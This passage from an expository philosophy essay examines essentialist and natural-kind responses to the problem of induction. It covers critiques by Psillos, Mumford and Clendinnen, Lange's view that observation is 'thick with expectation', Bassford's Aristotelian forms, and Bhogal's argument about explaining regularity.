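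Ellis and Sankey rely on inference to the best explanation here. Psillos accepts that natural kinds may well be the best explanation of the success of science, but he argues that the kinds don't need essences for this, since it would be enough if certain properties in fact went together. He adds that induction can be reliable in our world without working in every possible world, and that inference to the best explanation needs a defence as much as induction does. Psillos also quotes Ellis's admission that a solution to the problem of induction "must ultimately be epistemological", meaning that it has to concern our reasons for belief and not only what the world is like.

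Stephen Mumford made a similar charge in *Kinds, essences, powers* (2005). He notes that a person can believe in natural kinds and causal powers without believing in essences. He cites Nathan Salmon (not the Wesley Salmon who criticised Strawson), who showed that Kripke and Putnam's theory of reference does not entail essentialism. Ellis's remaining argument is that essentialism is worth accepting for its benefits, such as making the laws of nature necessary and solving the problem of induction. Mumford objects that these look like assumptions of the theory rather than benefits. Ellis's 1998 paper on induction supports this objection, because in it he says he *assumes* that many essential properties are dispositions and that causal processes display the powers of the things involved. Those assumptions already contain much of what he needs to predict how things will behave.

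Clendinnen (1998), in *Note on Howard Sankey's "Induction and Natural Kinds"*, pointed out that all the members of a kind that we have examined may share a property that other members lack. For example, a chemist's samples are rarely pure, and many elements have isotopes that differ physically. Clendinnen argued that if the theory of natural kinds guaranteed that a shared property extends to every member, every careful induction that has failed would refute it. If the theory claims only that such inductions probably succeed, we need to know how probable success is, which requires further assumptions about how many kinds of thing there are and how likely each hypothesis was to begin with.

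Clendinnen also noticed an odd consequence of Sankey's original argument. If induction is justified because natural kinds explain the success of science, then the people who made the first scientific discoveries, before science had become successful, were all reasoning without justification.

Clendinnen himself proposes that we can *presume* that an observed pattern is due to a necessity without claiming to know it. Troops clearing a captured town do not know whether there is a sniper in a particular house, but they are wise to act as if there were. If the pattern is due to a necessity, or at least to a stable tendency, predictions based on it will generally succeed. If it is a coincidence, we have no rational way to choose between predictions, so we lose nothing by presuming a necessity. This resembles Reichenbach's defence of induction, but Clendinnen applies it to the particular pattern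 we have observed. He overlooks a third possibility, which Beebee later made central to her argument. The necessity might be real and still lapse tonight, so we would also have to presume that it won't.

Clendinnen still thought that science had made a strong case for Ellis's natural kinds. But he thought it had done so through simpler inductions, so the kinds cannot justify those inductions.

### Can we see that something belongs to a kind?

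Marc Lange, an American philosopher of science, tries to stop the sceptic at an earlier point. Bassford explains that Hume and Leibniz both thought the senses give us only particular facts, so we always need a further premise to connect observed cases with unobserved ones. Lange denies this for observations that sort things into natural kinds. When astronomers report that a star is a Cepheid, a kind of star that brightens and dims in a regular cycle, they are already committed to Cepheids being alike in certain respects. Lange calls such observations "thick with expectation". He thinks nobody can sort things into a kind while having no expectations about its other members, just as nobody can judge an action brave and then wonder whether it is praiseworthy at all. So the expectation is not an extra premise that needs its own justification.

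The sceptic will ask how we know that there are any natural kinds. Lange replies that we can see them. He rejects the view, common since Locke, that we perceive only appearances and have to infer the things behind them. A trained musician hears that the oboe is out of tune, without first hearing a set of pitches and working it out. Likewise, an astronomer can learn to see that a star is a Cepheid.

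Bassford finds this more convincing than Sankey's reliabilist reply to the sceptic. Lange objects that such replies give the sceptic no reason to think that induction is reliable.

Lange is probably right that scientists don't first collect bare observations and then add a premise about uniformity. But we can always describe what we see in terms that carry fewer expectations. An astronomer who reports at dawn that the Earth's steady rotation has brought the sun into view has, in Lange's sense, already committed herself to expecting another sunrise. Someone who doubts this can accept only that a bright disc has appeared in the east. The sceptic's question then becomes whether the astronomer is entitled to the fuller report.

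Bassford raises a similar objection. A medical student learns to see lung cancer on an X-ray film where she once saw nothing in particular, and having the concept of lung cancer leads her to expect an untreated patient to get worse. She might instead have learned the concept of something exactly like lung cancer until a certain date, and like a flamingo afterwards. She would then have picked out the same films but expected something different. Bassford argues that Lange's theory does not explain why she is justified in using our concept rather than the other. Bassford also thinks the theory is too narrow, because it leaves out cars and other artefacts.

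Bassford's remedy is to adopt more of Aristotle, replacing natural kinds with substantial forms. A thing's substantial form is what makes it the sort of thing it is. On Bassford's account, there are forms of cars and tables as well as of oak trees, but not of things like beans in a bag. He also adopts what Aristotle called *epagoge*, the mind's ability to take in the form itself after meeting enough examples, so that our concept *is* that form. On this account, the medical student received her concept of lung cancer from the cases she saw, much as we receive our perceptions. She didn't choose it from among several, so she needs no argument for preferring it.

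But people have also acquired concepts that match no form. Bassford mentions witches, and jade is another example. People who saw witches presumably felt that they were perceiving what was there. If the mind sometimes takes in a real form and sometimes only seems to, we need a way to tell which has happened. The usual way is to check whether predictions that use the concept come true, which is itself induction. Even someone who has grasped a thing's true form does not know from that which forms the things around her will have tomorrow.

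### An explanation of regularity, if nature is regular

Beebee allows that necessitarians may have one advantage. If everyone agreed that nature is regular for all time, a Humean might be at fault for having no explanation of it. But she thinks this has nothing to do with our grounds for expecting nature to stay regular.

Bhogal disagrees in *Induction and the Glue of the World*. Bhogal assumes Beebee is right that neither side can convince the sceptic, but argues that Humeans are worse off at a second task, giving an account of the world that is coherent by one's own standards and on which we can learn from experience. They are worse off because we should not expect a pattern to continue if we think it has no explanation.

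If everyone in a medical sample who has a certain gene also has anaemia, but the researchers have good reason to think this is a fluke, they should not expect the same pattern outside the sample. Between 2000 and 2009, the amount of cheese Americans ate rose and fell almost exactly in step with the number who died tangled in their bedsheets, but nobody would use one to predict the other. Bhogal also uses an example from Galen Strawson, in which a screen sets the colour of every pixel at random ten times a second and, by an enormous fluke, appears to show a film of a woman putting a kettle on. Anyone who knows how the screen works should not expect the film to continue with the kettle boiling.

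If Humeans think that the regularities of nature have no explanation, they seem to be in the position of someone watching this screen. Bhogal concedes that most Humeans will deny holding this view, and defends a revised argument. The problem is most serious for the most basic regularities, which Humeans cannot explain by more general ones.

This is the best case for saying that necessity matters to induction, but the principle also counts against essentialists. Protons, electrons and the rest have existed every day so far, which is also a pattern. Ellis's essences explain how protons behave as long as they exist, but not why there are still protons each day. If we should never expect an unexplained pattern to continue, essentialists shouldn't expect the same kinds of things to exist tomorrow unless they can explain why kinds persist.

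So the essentialist's conditional claim about the sunrise needs the further condition that the same kinds of things continue to exist. If they do, they will go on behaving as they have, and their natures explain why. Someone who has just watched the sun set for the first time and wants to know whether it will come back would still need a reason to think that the condition holds.
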